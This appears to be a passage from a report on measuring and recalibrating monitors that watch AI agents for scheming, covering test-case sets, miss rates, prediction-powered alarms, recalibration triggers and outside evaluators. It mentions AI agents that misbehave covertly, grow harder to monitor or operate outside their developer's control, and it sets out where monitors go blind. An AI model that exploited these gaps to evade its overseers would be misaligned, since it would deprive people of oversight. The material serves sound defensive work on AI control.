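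Synthetic cases are the easiest to produce in large numbers. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* calls for an almost unlimited supply of agent transcripts with reliable labels, from sources that developers can refresh as the agents change. (Apollo Research tests AI systems for scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals.) One suggestion is to give an agent a side task along with its main one, so that developers can establish for certain whether the agent misbehaved.

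A large set of test cases can still be unrepresentative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found, in *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% depending on how the researchers prepared the test cases. Using ten times as many cases of one kind would make the estimated miss rate more precise for that kind only.

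Known dangerous cases are therefore most useful for comparing monitors. If a new version of a monitor misses recorded incidents that the old version caught, it has got worse in some respect, whether or not those incidents are typical. The random audit is better evidence of how many events the monitor misses in real traffic, despite its wide intervals.

### What changes after calibration

A new version of the watched model can reduce the monitor's recall without any visible sign. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-deployment tests indicate a weakening of several properties that make AI systems monitorable. If a new agent's misbehaviour is harder to recognise but its harmless work looks the same as before, the monitor raises as many false alerts as before but fewer real ones, and at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 few people would notice the drop.

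An activation probe needs retraining for each new watched model, because the activations it reads are different. A monitor that reads text can keep working, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that its old calibration carries over only if its error rates are the same whichever model wrote the text. The guard-model study by Liu and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that they are, since Llama Guard's calibration varied widely depending on which model had written the response.

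A new version of the monitor may score the same input differently, so the false-positive rate at the old threshold is no longer known. Companies that buy a monitor from a vendor may not know which version they are testing. *SITO* (2026), a commissioned outside test of a commercial text-safety service, reports that the vendor's published documentation described a different version of the model and gave no false-positive rate for harmless text. Before switching versions, an operator can run both on the same traffic for a few days and have people read the cases that only one flags.

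Traffic also changes when customers, tools or attackers change. New kinds of harmless work usually show up quickly as extra alerts, but new attacks may produce no alerts, and then only the audit can find them.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

A company that tests for change every week will eventually get a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that limits the chance of any false alarm over the whole deployment, however often the company tests. It combines a few human labels with many model-generated ones.

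Suppose a monitor raises 2,000 log-only alerts a week and the company wants to know what share are false. People label a random 100 and a judge model labels all of them. With $J$ for the judge's average and $Y$ for the people's, the estimate for one week is

$$\hat{R} = \eta\,J_{\text{unlabelled}} + \left(Y_{\text{labelled}} - \eta\,J_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

The number $\eta$ determines how much the estimate relies on the judge. If the judge marks 60% of the 1,900 other alerts as false, and marks 58% of the 100 labelled ones as false where people mark 50%, then with $\eta = 1$ the estimate is $60\% + 50\% - 58\% = 52\%$. The formula subtracts the judge's bias, as measured on the labelled alerts. The two terms with $\eta$ cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is inaccurate, provided the operator chooses $\eta$ using only earlier data.

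A good judge makes the estimate more precise. With 100 human labels alone, the standard error is 5 percentage points. Adding a judge that agrees with people on 90% of alerts reduces it to about 3.3 points, the same as using about 230 human labels.

The method then compares two bounds. Before deployment, the operator calculates an upper bound $U_0$ on the normal error rate. Each week, the operator calculates a lower bound $L_t$ on the average error rate since deployment began. The method raises an alarm when

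$$L_t > U_0 + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the increase the company will tolerate. The weekly bounds are wide enough to hold for all weeks at once, with a chosen probability. If $U_0$ has a 2.5% chance of being wrong and the whole series of lower bounds has another 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This doesn't require any assumption about the judge's accuracy, but it does require fresh human labels in every period, drawn at random. In experiments that included monitoring a language model with an LLM judge, the method detected harmful changes sooner than earlier methods.

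Because the alarm uses a running average, it is slow to detect a late change. If 50% of alerts are false for 50 weeks and the share then jumps to 80%, the average after five more weeks is only 52.7%. With a tolerance of ten points, the alarm couldn't go off until about 25 weeks after the jump. Restarting the calculation with each new version of the monitor or the watched model avoids much of this delay, but each restart brings another 5% chance of a false alarm.

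The method also doesn't make missed rare events easy to count. With the simplest bound in the paper, estimating the normal rate to within 1 in 10,000 would take about 150 million labels. The method uses tighter bounds, but the rule of three still applies, so it takes at least 30,000 human labels to show that a rate is below 1 in 10,000. The method is better suited to quantities common enough to measure, such as the share of alerts that are false or how often two monitors disagree.

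### When to recalibrate

A company can agree on its checks and triggers in advance, so that nobody has to decide after the fact whether a strange result matters. These are illustrative values for a monitor that averages 200 alerts a day from a million tasks, with a limit of 0.02% on false positives:

| Check | How often | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts | Daily | Below 150 or above 250 |
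| False alerts on 100,000 recent tasks | Monthly, and for each new watched model | 30 or more, where the limit allows 20 on average |
| Share of alerts that are false | Weekly | An alarm from prediction-powered monitoring |
| Recorded incidents and planted tests, scored by every layer | For each new monitor or watched model | A miss where the previous version succeeded |
| Audit of unflagged tasks, weighted by score | Continuously | Any severe miss, or more estimated misses than the company has agreed to accept |
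| Old cases that labellers judge again | Quarterly | More disagreement with the original labels than between two labellers |

If alerts were independent, the daily count would cross its limits by chance less than once a year. Real alerts cluster, so the company should use its own records to widen those limits.

The right response depends on what changed. If harmless tasks now score higher, setting a new threshold from fresh harmless traffic restores the false-positive rate. If only the base rate has changed, the threshold can stay, but the probabilities need a new base-rate correction. If the monitor no longer detects a kind of attack, recalibration won't help much, because a threshold low enough to catch it could give reviewers more false alarms than they can check. The company then needs a better monitor. The missed cases can help train it, but the company will need other cases to test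 it.

### Letting outsiders test the claims

Companies run nearly all these checks on themselves. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026), monika_j and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research propose that independent evaluators work inside AI developers and test six claims about the developers' monitors. Three of the claims are that the monitors cover every internal use of the models, that they would detect an agent operating outside the developer's control, and that they are trusted. The claim about trust needs testing because developers often build monitors from their own internal models.

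Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a trial at OpenAI, in which six evaluators will spend four months examining training, evaluations and internal use. OpenAI has agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends continuous assessments that include the monitoring of internal agents, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

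The claim that monitors would detect such an agent is about recall, and outsiders would need to read as many random transcripts as the company to test it. If six people each read 50 random transcripts a day for 80 working days, they would read 24,000. Finding nothing would show only that fewer than about 1 in 8,000 transcripts contained a missed event. They could learn more by inspecting the company's own audit, including how it chose the unflagged cases, how many it checked and who confirmed the results.
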